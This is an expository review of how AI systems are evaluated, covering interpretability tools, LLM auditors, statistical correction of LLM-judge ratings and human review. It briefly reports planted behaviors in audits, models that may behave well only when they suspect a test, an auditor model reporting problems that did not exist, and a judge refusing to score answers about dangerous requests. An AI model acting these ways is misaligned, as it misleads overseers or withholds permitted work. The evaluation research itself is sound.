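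The researchers then gave another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. None of the three activation-reading tools they tested, which included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, improved its predictions. The tools also did not improve predictions by models from OpenAI and Google, and an automated overnight search for better prompts and settings did not help either.

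Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference from earlier audits. A planted behavior often appears in the activations as a concept with no obvious connection to the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In an ordinary error, the cause is already in the prompt. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behavior but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behavior, the causal link appeared explicitly in one tool's output in only 0.6% of cases.

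This is good evidence against relying on these three tools to explain ordinary errors. It is weaker evidence against interpretability in general, because the test excluded methods that change the model's activations, such as the edits that removed bias from hiring models. The researchers excluded those methods because a predictor that could intervene would be close to running the experiment itself.

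An evaluator can usually run the experiment, and a full investigation costs only about one or two dollars. Evaluators most need tools that read activations for questions that no edit to the prompt can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. The results on ordinary errors are discouraging for such questions, but they come from tests that didn't include them.

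Asking the model to predict its own behavior may not provide special insight either. Karvonen and colleagues successfully trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own answers, but each model was no better at predicting itself than the other model was after training on the same data. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found that a model's own explanations were more informative than other models'. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both results could be right.

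In the hate speech study, direct tests were also better than explanations for comparing the fairness of models. Wang and colleagues tried ranking models by how strongly they relied on words for race, gender or religion, but swapping those words in a sample of comments gave a more consistent ranking. The explanations were better at finding individual biased predictions. When the researchers swapped the racial group mentioned, the half of one model's predictions that relied most on racial words changed by an average of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for the other half. GPT-OSS-120B, a language model used as a judge, separated biased from unbiased predictions much less clearly, with average changes of 4.4 and 2.4 points.

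That makes explanations a reasonable way to choose cases for review. But using them this way requires a list of sensitive words, and a reviewer who has that list could often do the swap instead.

### Finding faults with queries, and reporting too many

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how much an auditor can find without any internal access to models that predict death or disability after a stroke. They took eight models trained on real patients and made 24 flawed copies. In some copies, the model underestimated risk for a subgroup, such as older patients with a certain symptom, so that a risk of 50% became 27%. In others, a known risk factor had the opposite of its normal effect, or risk jumped implausibly at some age or blood pressure.

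GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could run code and query the model any number of times, but it could not see the model's workings. Its instructions didn't mention planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

The researchers wrote a script that found all 24 flaws. They knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors, while GPT-6 Astra had neither advantage. A company that knows its likely problems should probably write such a script. A language model is more useful for problems the company has not listed, though this experiment can't show how well it would find entirely different kinds of flaw.

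In the audits, GPT-6 Astra also reported 1,089 other problems that Liu and Yang could check, or about 11 per audit. They had expected no more than 10% to fail the check they specified in advance, but 60% did. Most of the failed reports described something real that was too small to pass the threshold, but 15% of all the reports described problems that Liu and Yang could not find in the model at all.

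A list like this would be useful to the résumé company only if someone checked every item. A program could check a claim such as "the screener scores applicants over 55 lower than similar younger applicants," but a person would have to decide whether a confirmed gap was large enough to matter and whether the job justified it. People may also accept the list too readily, as the Greek teachers did with marks they believed came from an AI.

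### Why results for AI auditors may not apply to people

AuditBench, Pando, the prompt-editing study and the clinical audit all used AI auditors, so their results are not evidence about how well people use the same tools. An AI agent can send a model hundreds of queries and compare the answers, so an explanation may add little. A recruiter with an hour can't do that, and a short list of influential features might save them a lot of reading. Activation tools could also be more useful to an interpretability researcher, who can tell a meaningful pattern from noise, than they were to Haiku 4.5.

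People could also do worse with explanations than AI agents do. A reviewer may trust a chart because it looks familiar, or stop looking after finding one plausible reason for a decision. The human studies give some support for using explanations to draw attention to a disadvantaged group or a sensitive input, but they don't show that explanations help people find bias they would otherwise have missed or make fairer decisions afterward.

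A fairly simple way to test directly whether explanations help would be to plant several biases in a résumé screener and give it to recruiters and AI agents, each with and without explanations. Researchers would need to count false reports as well as biases found, because reviewers who flagged everything would find every bias but be of little help.

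## Correcting machine ratings with a small human sample

A machine judge can rate every summary the résumé screener writes. Recruiters set the standard, but they have time to read only a few hundred summaries. An evaluator can have recruiters rate a random sample, compare their ratings with the judge's on the same summaries, and use the comparison to correct the judge's ratings of the rest. With a suitable correction, a bad judge saves less human work but doesn't bias the result.

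Without a correction, extra machine ratings narrow the confidence interval around the judge's average rather than the recruiters' average. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports this pattern on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where intervals from a single judge failed to contain the target value more often as the sample grew.

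Raw scores from an LLM judge can produce false positives even when the judge agrees closely with people. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran statistical tests on raw judge scores in simulations. For many agreement measures, false positives were most common when agreement was "almost perfect." This is likely because, when a judge's scores have little random noise, even a slight preference for one system's style can look statistically significant.

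### How prediction-powered inference works

The best-known correction is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose that people and the judge both rate L items, and the judge alone rates U others. The estimate is

λ × (machine mean on U) + mean over L of (human rating − λ × machine rating),

where λ is a number that sets how much weight the machine ratings get.

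If both sets are random samples, the estimate is unbiased for any λ that the evaluator fixes in advance, however wrong the judge is. Let θ be the share of all summaries that recruiters would accept if they read every one, and m the share that the judge would accept. On average, the first term is λm and the second is θ − λm, so m cancels out and the sum is θ.

Rearranging the formula makes it more intuitive:

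human mean on L + λ × (machine mean on U − machine mean on L).

The evaluator starts with the recruiters' acceptance rate. If the judge rates the recruiters' sample higher than the other summaries, the sample was probably a bit better than usual, so the formula lowers the estimate. Even if the judge's ratings are far too high, they don't distort the estimate as long as they are too high by the same amount on both sets.

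Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original 2023 method. A later version, PPI++, uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise:

λ = covariance of human and machine ratings / [(1 + L/U) × variance of machine ratings].

The covariance measures how much the two ratings rise and fall together. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes-or-no ratings, no standard estimator that uses only the ratings can do much better than this one in large samples.

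### A worked example

Recruiters read 200 randomly chosen summaries and mark each one acceptable or not. The judge rates the same 200.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters accept | 126 (63%) | 6 (3%) | 132 (66%) |
| Recruiters reject | 34 (17%) | 34 (17%) | 68 (34%) |
| Total | 160 (80%) | 40 (20%) | 200 |

The judge also rates 2,000 other summaries and accepts 78% of them. With λ = 1, the estimate is 78% + (66% − 80%) = 64%.

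The covariance is 0.63 − 0.66 × 0.80 = 0.102, and the variance of the judge's ratings is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The best λ is therefore 0.102 / (1.1 × 0.16), or about 0.58, which gives an estimate of 66% + 0.58 × (78% − 80%) = 64.8%.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters alone (λ = 0) | 66% | 3.35 points | 200 |
| Correction with λ = 1 | 64% | 3.1 points | 227 |
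| Correction with λ = 0.58 | 64.8% | 2.9 points | 271 |
| Judge alone | 78% | 0.9 points | – |

Using the judge alone gives by far the smallest standard error, but its 95% interval of about 76% to 80% excludes all the other estimates. The company would be very confident in a number about 13 points too high.

Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, define the effective sample size as the number of human labels that would give the same precision with no machine labels. Here the 200 human labels and 2,200 machine ratings give the same precision as about 271 human labels alone. Using the judge therefore saved the recruiters from labeling about 71 more summaries, which would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes at two minutes each.

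### How much human work a judge saves

With the best λ, the effective sample size is

L / [1 − ρ² × U / (L + U)],

where ρ is the correlation between human and machine ratings. In the example, ρ is 0.54. As U grows, the effective sample size approaches L / (1 − ρ²), or about 282. The first 2,000 extra machine ratings therefore provide most of the possible benefit, and another million would be worth only about ten more human labels.

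The judge agrees with the recruiters on 80% of the summaries, but the squared correlation, ρ², is only 0.29, so the judge can save at most 29% of the human work. A judge with a correlation of 0.9 could make the 200 labels as informative as 1,053, while one with a correlation of 0.3 could make them only as informative as 220. Running the judge on more items does not raise these limits.

In a simulation, Merad and colleagues got a result close to the formula's. At a correlation of 0.9, 500 human labels and 1,000 machine labels were worth about 1,100 human labels. They also tested a real judge on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations with AI assistants that experts had labeled as safe or risky. The judge rated about 65.5% of the conversations as risky, 13 percentage points more than the experts did, and its correlation with them was 0.59. Intervals based on the judge alone contained the experts'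 rate far less often than they should have, while the corrected intervals contained it about as often as intended. By the formula, 100 expert labels and the judge's ratings of the other 468 conversations would be worth about 140 expert labels.

An evaluator should therefore choose a judge by its correlation with people rather than its rate of agreement. For this reason, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proposes ranking automated metrics by their average squared correlation with human ratings. A value of 0.4 means an evaluator needs about 40% fewer human labels for the same precision. In repeated samples from machine translation data, this measure strongly tracked the savings in human labels. Even a metric that tends to disagree with people can help, because the best λ is then negative.

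Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using when its squared correlation with human ratings is at least 0.4, and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The judge in the example falls between these thresholds.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, tested GPT-5.2 as a judge on a much larger set of real preferences. They started with about 55,000 comparisons of two models' answers by users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and had 39,716 left after removing ties. GPT-5.2 picked the same answer as the user 68% of the time.

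They then tried to estimate how often one model, GPT-4-1106-Preview, beat its opponents. GPT-5.2 agreed with users on 72% of this model's 5,360 comparisons, but the correlation was only 0.18, which implies a saving of about 3%. The model won 76% of the time. A judge that always picked it would therefore have agreed with users more often than GPT-5.2 did, but would have been useless for this estimate.

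Prediction-powered inference with a tuned λ was only slightly better than human labels alone. Xu and Sun got a clearer improvement by training a simple classifier to predict from the text when GPT-5.2 would agree with users, then using GPT-5.2's ratings only on the comparisons where the classifier predicted agreement. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' result, because the classifier uses information that isn't in the ratings. But the classifier also has to learn from human labels, so a team starting from scratch should include those when counting how many labels it needs.

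### When the correction fails

The most important requirement is that people rate a random sample. If recruiters read only the summaries that the judge rates with low confidence, the company will overestimate the judge's error, because the judge makes the most mistakes on those. Suppose the judge has low confidence on 20% of summaries, and its acceptance rate is 30 points too high on those but only 10 points too high on the rest. Its overall error is then 14 points. If the recruiters read only that 20%, the company would subtract 30 points instead of 14 and estimate that 48% of summaries are acceptable instead of 64%.

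The company can still use the judge's confidence if it samples at random within each confidence level and weights the results by how common each level is. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this without a judge, using GPT-5.5's confidence in its own answers to exam-style questions. With 200 labels, the typical error in its estimated accuracy was 2.5 points when each level's share of the labels matched its share of the answers. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Taking the same number of labels from every level gave an error of 4.6 points, because the model was highly confident most of the time and too many labels went to rare confidence levels.

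A correction also applies only to the judge and system it came from. Similarly, the Remote Labor Index judge's threshold stopped working on newer models. The company would need fresh human labels after each major change to the screener, and preferably a few every week.

Checking every week also makes false alarms more likely. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the company runs it 52 times a year on separate samples, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%. Merad and colleagues' software avoids this with wider intervals, called confidence sequences, that keep the total false alarm rate low however often the company checks.

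Small samples are risky because the evaluator must estimate the best λ from the same few labels. A tuned λ is guaranteed to do at least as well as human labels alone only in large samples. Merad and colleagues recommend the usual intervals when there are roughly 50 or more human labels. For smaller samples they recommend a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much the estimate varies. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15.

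Finally, the method treats the human labels as correct. If recruiters mistakenly reverse a random 10% of their verdicts, a true acceptance rate of 66% will appear as 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.1, or 62.8%, and adding more machine ratings will not correct the error. Random errors also reduce the savings by lowering the correlation with the judge. When a summary could reasonably be judged either acceptable or unacceptable, the correction reproduces whichever answer the recruiters gave when they had to choose.

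### Why a fairness audit needs labels from every group

A correction that is accurate overall can still be wrong for every group. Suppose 60% of the summaries are about applicants in group A and 40% are about applicants in group B, and the judge accepts 78% in each group. The recruiters would accept 68% in group A but only 58% in group B, perhaps because the screener garbles foreign qualifications and the judge doesn't detect the errors. The overall correction would lower the judge's 78% to 64% in both groups, which is too low for group A and too high for group B.

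| | Group A | Group B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Recruiters would accept | 68% | 58% | 64% |
| Judge's excess | 10 points | 20 points | 14 points |
| After subtracting the overall excess | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The overall figure is right, but the corrected figures show no gap between the groups when the real gap is 10 points. The company can avoid this error only by having recruiters rate summaries from both groups and correcting each group separately.

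Comparing these groups takes many more labels than making an overall estimate. The company would need about 360 human labels in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. If the judge rated a very large number of summaries and its ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with the recruiters' ratings within each group, about 260 human labels per group would be enough.

Small groups need oversampling. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, a random sample of 200 will include only about ten of its members. The company could instead take a fixed number from each group at random, then weight the groups by size when it calculates the overall figure. Merad and colleagues also recommend a separate λ for each group, because a judge may follow people's ratings well in one part of the data and poorly in another.

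The company can use recruiters' ratings more efficiently when it has paired summaries, such as those from its test that changed only the applicant's first name. Gao and colleagues apply prediction-powered inference to the difference between two translation systems' scores on the same text. The company could do the same with the difference between the scores for the man's and the woman's summaries, with recruiters scoring both versions in a random sample of pairs. How much this helps depends on how well the judge's differences correlate with the recruiters'. That correlation could be much lower than the one for individual scores, because most pairs are nearly identical and give the judge little real difference to detect.

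### Correcting for a judge's error rates

An older method starts from two facts about the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of acceptable summaries it accepts, 126 of 132 in the example, or 95.5%. Its specificity is the share of unacceptable summaries it rejects, 34 of 68, or 50%. If p is the judge's acceptance rate on the new summaries, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the true rate is

(p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

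This gives (0.78 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.955 + 0.50 − 1), or 61.6%. The formula comes from medical screening, where it corrects the share of positive tests to estimate how many people have a disease.

The company has to estimate the judge's error rates from 200 labels, which gives a standard error of about 6 points. Dividing by 0.455 more than doubles every error in the numerator. If the company knew the error rates exactly, the standard error would be about 2 points, better than prediction-powered inference with the same data. As it is, the company would do much better to use the recruiters' ratings alone. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than correcting with estimated error rates, even with λ = 1.

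Choi and colleagues found that correcting a machine judge's ratings for its error rates seldom reduces the number of human labels needed. Eight models judged one another's answers to exam-style questions with known answers, and the researchers compared how many human labels two methods would need for the same precision. One method used the labels to estimate a judge's error rates, and the other used them to check a random sample of answers. Estimating error rates took fewer labels in only 6 of 56 pairs of models on a text benchmark, and in none of the 56 on a benchmark with images. Even these results favored the error-rate method, because the comparison assumed an ideal mix of right and wrong answers and unlimited free machine ratings. Once the cost of running the judge is included, the method would save money in the best of the six pairs if a human label cost more than about 9 cents, but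 in the worst only if it cost more than $21.55.

A judge's high accuracy often didn't help. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using its judgments would have taken four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate while providing no information. The precision of the correction depends heavily on the gap between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

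Reusing a machine judge's error rates from one model to correct its ratings of another can give the wrong result, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison that assumed the same error rates for both models, the corrected estimates put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. An evaluator can check the assumption only by collecting labels for each model, which removes much of the saving from reusing the rates.

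Error rates are more useful when the evaluator wants to understand the judge. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use them to test whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. They accept that their test may be weaker than prediction-powered inference because it shows where the judge goes wrong. Suppose the company wants fewer than 40% of summaries to be unacceptable. This judge rejects 50% of unacceptable summaries and 4.5% of acceptable ones, so for a system exactly at the limit it would reject 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 4.5%, or about 23%. It rejected slightly fewer of the 2,000 summaries, 22%, but the test lowers the cutoff to about 18% because the error rates are uncertain, so the screener fails. The screener would just pass an ordinary test based only on the 200 human labels, where 34% of summaries were unacceptable. With better judges, Feng and colleagues' test can be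 more powerful than one using human labels alone, and they derive the exact conditions.

Another option when labels are scarce is to limit the judge's estimated error rates to a plausible range. Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges calculated from the human labels. This can introduce some bias, but it prevents a few unusual labels from producing absurd error rates. Their method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike. A version with separate error rates for each level of the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, and helped most when there were few human labels.

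### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

The methods above estimate an average. An evaluator who instead needs a verdict on each item may want to know whether a machine judge can replace one of several human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It requires at least three human raters and a random sample of 50 to 100 items.

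The evaluator sets one rater aside and checks, item by item, whether the judge's rating or that rater's is closer to the ratings of the others, then repeats this for each of the other raters. This method compares the judge and the rater with the same people, which avoids the unfair comparison with an average that made some judges in earlier studies look better than they were.

Suppose three recruiters rate 100 summaries, and we compare the judge with the first recruiter by how closely each matches the other two. The judge is closer on 10 summaries, the recruiter is closer on 15, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well on 85% of summaries and the recruiter on 90%. The judge is 5 points behind, but the test includes an allowance, ε, because the judge is much cheaper than a recruiter. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.15 when the raters are skilled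 and 0.2 when they are experts. With 0.15, the judge must be less than 15 points behind. It has a margin of 10 points, which is two standard errors here, so it beats this recruiter before a correction for running several tests. The judge passes overall if it beats at least half of the recruiters.

A judge can therefore pass while being slightly worse than every rater it replaces. That may be acceptable for labeling thousands of routine summaries, but it doesn't justify reporting the judge's raw acceptance rate, which can still be biased.

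The original test works poorly when different people rate different items, as crowdworkers usually do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror et al., 2026) adapts it to this case. For each item, a program draws three human ratings and replaces one with the judge's. It then measures how much this changes agreement across all items. The judge passes if the data show that disagreement rises by less than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.60 on a chance-corrected scale, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement with the judge on the panel must stay above 0.56.

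They tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), and in 95 (47%) when each used its best prompting method. Results depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed on one dataset, but none passed on several others, including one about hate speech. One image dataset had known right answers, so they could check the test directly. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical human rater, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

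Passing the test is weaker evidence that a judge can replace human raters when those raters barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass by siding with the majority. Such judges usually passed in simulations where a larger and a smaller group of raters saw things differently. At the company whose three older reviewers objected to "surprisingly energetic," a judge that sided with the other reviewers would look like a good replacement. Running the test separately within each group addresses this, but requires at least three raters from each group for every item.

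### A judge that passed on human writing and failed on AI writing

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) used the alternative annotator test in a study of German law. Each exam task describes a case, and the answer must identify the relevant legal rule, explain its elements and apply them to the facts. The researchers chose 45 answers to 15 tasks. For each task, one answer came from a person working alone, one from a person using AI and one from an AI model alone. Three reviewers graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it, and the task's creator also graded it.

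The highest and lowest of the three blind grades for an answer differed by an average of 24 points out of 100. A spread this wide is normal for the field. In an earlier German study, 23 graders marked the same 15 exams, and the grades for each exam spanned an average of about 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, did well by the usual measures. Its grades correlated at 0.76 with the blind reviewers' average, and its average grade was almost identical to theirs. On human-written answers, it passed the test against the blind reviewers, beating three of the five. Claude Opus 4.7 also passed, and four other judges failed.

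The researchers also used the task creator's grade as the standard and tested whether the judge came as close to it as the blind reviewers did. GPT-5.4-mini again beat three of five reviewers on human-written answers, but none on AI-written answers. The winning rate fell for all six judges, including those from different companies, so favoritism toward a judge's own model family probably isn't the explanation. Nagl and colleagues found that AI-written answers were often well structured but based on the wrong legal rules, or long but shallow. Such faults may be harder for a judge to detect than those in a student's answer.

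However, the samples were very small. Each reviewer graded only 7 to 21 of the answers, well below the recommended 50 to 100, and the 95% interval for the main judge's winning rate ran from 0.15 to 0.95. So neither the pass nor the failure is conclusive. A small sample also makes failure more likely, because a judge passes this test only if there is enough evidence that it is good enough. With only 15 AI-written answers, a fairly good judge could have failed to beat any reviewer. But the correlation with the blind reviewers also fell, from 0.76 on human-written answers to 0.64 on AI-written ones, which suggests that at least part of the decline is real.

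An evaluator should therefore test a judge on the kind of output it will grade. The résumé company may have a convenient file of old summaries that recruiters wrote and rated, but a judge that did well on those could still miss mistakes in the screener's summaries, which are all AI-written.

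## Dividing the work between experts, affected people and machines

Correcting a machine judge's ratings with a small sample of recruiters' ratings brings its average into line with theirs, but doesn't show whether the recruiters were asked the right question. If the company asks them whether summaries read well, and applicants care whether the summaries are complete, the company will get an unbiased estimate of the wrong quality.

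| Step | Who decides | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the purpose | Managers, with recruiters and applicants | Compare possible targets on past data |
| Writing criteria | Recruiters who have read real summaries | Suggest criteria and draft rules from comments |
| Rating | Recruiters, on a sample | Rate the rest and check exact facts such as dates |
| Checking disputed cases | Recruiters on facts, applicants on what offends or harms them | Find the disputes |
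| Watching the system in use | Someone with the authority to suspend it | Rescore outputs and flag changes |

Applicants should help set the purpose in the first step because the company never meets those the screener wrongly rejects. If managers set the purpose alone, they may leave those errors out.

### A team that replaced its experts

Teams under time pressure tend to move work from experts to whoever is available. Between June and August 2025, Szymanski and colleagues saw this at a private US university, where three developers were building InstructAI, a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. One of the researchers joined the team, observed about 71 hours of work, and interviewed the developers and their experts. The experts were educators at the university's teaching center, whose consultants advise instructors professionally.

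The developers wanted recordings of real consultations to train the chatbot and to judge its answers against. But recording needed consent, and could have discouraged instructors from coming or from speaking freely. The developers instead staged some consultations with four recruits, but these produced too little material, which took too long to clean. They then built a simulator that played an instructor with a problem, and eighteen experts typed replies to it, producing more than 130 dialogues. This was still too few for training, so the developers generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues in the same style, but didn't evaluate them directly before using them.

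Getting criteria was also hard. The developers drafted some from online guides to good practice, but found them generic. They then paid experts to attend three 90-minute workshops, two to a workshop. The experts edited the draft, compared a machine judge's scores with their own views of the same answers, and tried the chatbot. Where they disagreed with the judge, they clarified the wording or adjusted the scale. But they couldn't rerun the judge to see whether an edit had helped, so they made only minor changes. Some also kept losing track of whether they were assessing the chatbot or the criteria.

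The team next asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers. The experts found this tedious because they had to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied and justify every score. The developers took over the rating, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. They also adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings were closer to the manual ones, then used the judge to compare their chatbot with a standard GPT model.

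So the experts set the standard, but developers and software imitating them did most of the later rating. A developer can catch an obviously wrong answer, but is less likely to notice plausible advice that an experienced consultant would never give. Short typed replies in the simulator had already left out much of the reasoning behind the experts' advice. One expert also felt uneasy about giving "tips and tricks" to a system that might take over the job.

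The study is qualitative and follows one team before its chatbot went into use, so it can't show how much these substitutions reduced quality. One expert suggested letting experts change a criterion and immediately see the judge's new scores, which would have been a fairly easy improvement. The team could also have kept a small random sample for experts to rate at the end, which would have shown how well the developers imitated them.

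### Why criteria change during grading

Even with better tools, the experts might not have been able to settle the criteria in a workshop. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), nine people with coding experience used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes automated checks for them. The user grades some outputs, and EvalGen picks the checks that best match those grades. The outputs were lists of entities, such as company names, that a language model had extracted from tweets.

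Grading outputs changed participants' criteria, a change Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. As one participant put it, "it's hard to know until you see it." Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, at first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the lists varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

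Consistent grades can hide the drift. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, just to match earlier grades. This would improve the grader's score on an agreement statistic.

More time might not have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and new outputs could prompt new changes. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes. If they are right, changing the underlying model can lead people to revise criteria they thought were finished.

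One short study of nine people can't show how common drift is, but later work found similar behavior. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), some participants made their criteria more precise as they evaluated, while others broadened them. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), people who had seen outputs were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability. The paper asks whether this is genuine drift or only a reaction to those outputs.

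A recruiter who realizes on the thirtieth summary that summaries should mention professional licenses has learned something about the job, but one who stops insisting on exact dates because the screener so often gets them wrong is adjusting the standard to fit the screener's errors. The company could tell which has happened by asking recruiters who haven't seen any of the screener's summaries whether they would accept the new rule.

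A rubric fixed in advance will probably miss faults that people recognize only when they see them, but revising it makes scores hard to compare over time. Suppose 70% of summaries passed in March and 60% passed in June, after recruiters added a criterion. If only 55% of the March summaries pass under the June rubric, the screener has improved even though its pass rate fell. The company should therefore let recruiters read a few dozen summaries before they write the rubric, and regrade a set of old summaries whenever they change it.

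Dropping criteria has a similar drawback. The InstructAI developers looked for criteria that separated their chatbot from the GPT model, and considered a criterion unimportant if most scores on it were perfect. This is reasonable for choosing between two models, but a later version could start failing a criterion that nobody checks any more.

Software can help people put their standards into words. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) reports that several evaluation tools still require criteria at the start, and argues for deriving them from examples instead. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) tries to learn criteria from experts' comments on documents. Its refined rubrics generally covered more of the criteria in a reference rubric, but in some fields they also included more criteria that didn't belong. Overall agreement with the reference improved in four of six fields.

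Leaving the whole job to a model is riskier. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may write better rubrics. A company can easily check whether a rubric helps by running the judge with and without it on cases with known answers.

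This work on criteria helps only if the LLM judge follows them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by reversing the meaning of a criterion while leaving the chatbot's answer unchanged. A judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time, but the judge tested did so for only 16.8% of answers from one chatbot and 32.2% from another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers may have missed some poor ones when they checked them by hand. Even so, the rates are low enough that anyone who revises a rubric should try the same test on their own judge.

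### Which cases people should read

Once a machine judge does most of the rating, the company has to choose which summaries its recruiters still read, and each of the usual rules for choosing them misses something.

| How cases reach people | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Estimating how common faults are | Rare faults |
| Low machine confidence | Finding cases the judge finds hard | Confident mistakes |
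| Disagreement between judges | Finding faults that only some judges catch | Mistakes that all the judges make |
| Complaints | Finding harms nobody thought to look for | Harms that people can't see or don't report |

A random sample of 200 summaries has only an 18% chance of including a fault that affects one summary in 1,000. Sending people the summaries that the automated judge is least confident about is more efficient if its confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong. But a judge that lacks information about a foreign qualification may fail to detect that a summary has garbled it, and pass the summary with high confidence.

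Complaints can reveal faults that the rubric doesn't cover, such as an application form with no place for a relevant certificate. However, rejected applicants don't normally see the screener's summary, and recruiters don't see the rejected applicants, so neither group has much chance of noticing a wrongful rejection. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the screener is fair.

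If recruiters review only the summaries on which two model judges disagree, they won't see the errors that both judges miss. This rule is probably the most tempting one, because agreement looks like confirmation. Say 100 of 2,000 summaries contain a serious error, and each judge misses 40 of them. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 16. But models with similar training may miss the same errors, so suppose that both miss 30. Each judge then misses ten that the other catches, and recruiters will see those 20 errors but not the 30 that both missed.

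Adding a third judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the German law study by Nagl and colleagues, six AI judges from several companies all matched human graders less well on AI-written answers than on human-written ones. Having people check a random sample is a better safeguard. If recruiters read 200 of the 2,000 summaries at random, they should see about three of the 30 shared errors, and they have a 96% chance of seeing at least one. The sample is too small to find all the errors, but large enough to show that agreement between the judges can't be trusted.

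I expect most companies to need a mixture, such as recruiters spending half their time on randomly chosen summaries and half on cases involving disagreements, low confidence or complaints.

 

Only the random half should go into the estimate of how many summaries are acceptable, unless the company reweights the rest.

*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns that people and machine judges share some biases, so combining them can compound an error instead of correcting it. If a recruiter and a machine judge both favor long summaries, the recruiter will confirm that bias when reviewing a disputed case.

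For disputes over errors that someone can verify, such as a dangerous drug combination or a false legal citation, the review recommends stricter checks by experts and a cautious default. For disputes over taste or culture, it recommends keeping the different views on record. According to the review, disagreement among experts is often more informative than agreement among people who lack the knowledge to see the problem.

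Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, divided grading between fixed rules, machines and people in a way that others could copy. They tested 18 models on dangerous requests, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A fixed rule graded the answers where one existed, and two machine judges from different companies independently graded the rest. Two people then rated a random sample without seeing the judges' scores. The judges agreed with the human raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.82.

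One judge in their study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 of the sampled answers, and none of the four routing rules covers refusals. The most dangerous material is probably the most likely to trigger them, so people should read those cases rather than drop them.

### When AI helps the reviewer

A recruiter who checks a disputed summary will often have the judge's verdict on the screen, and so decides with AI help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that on average people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

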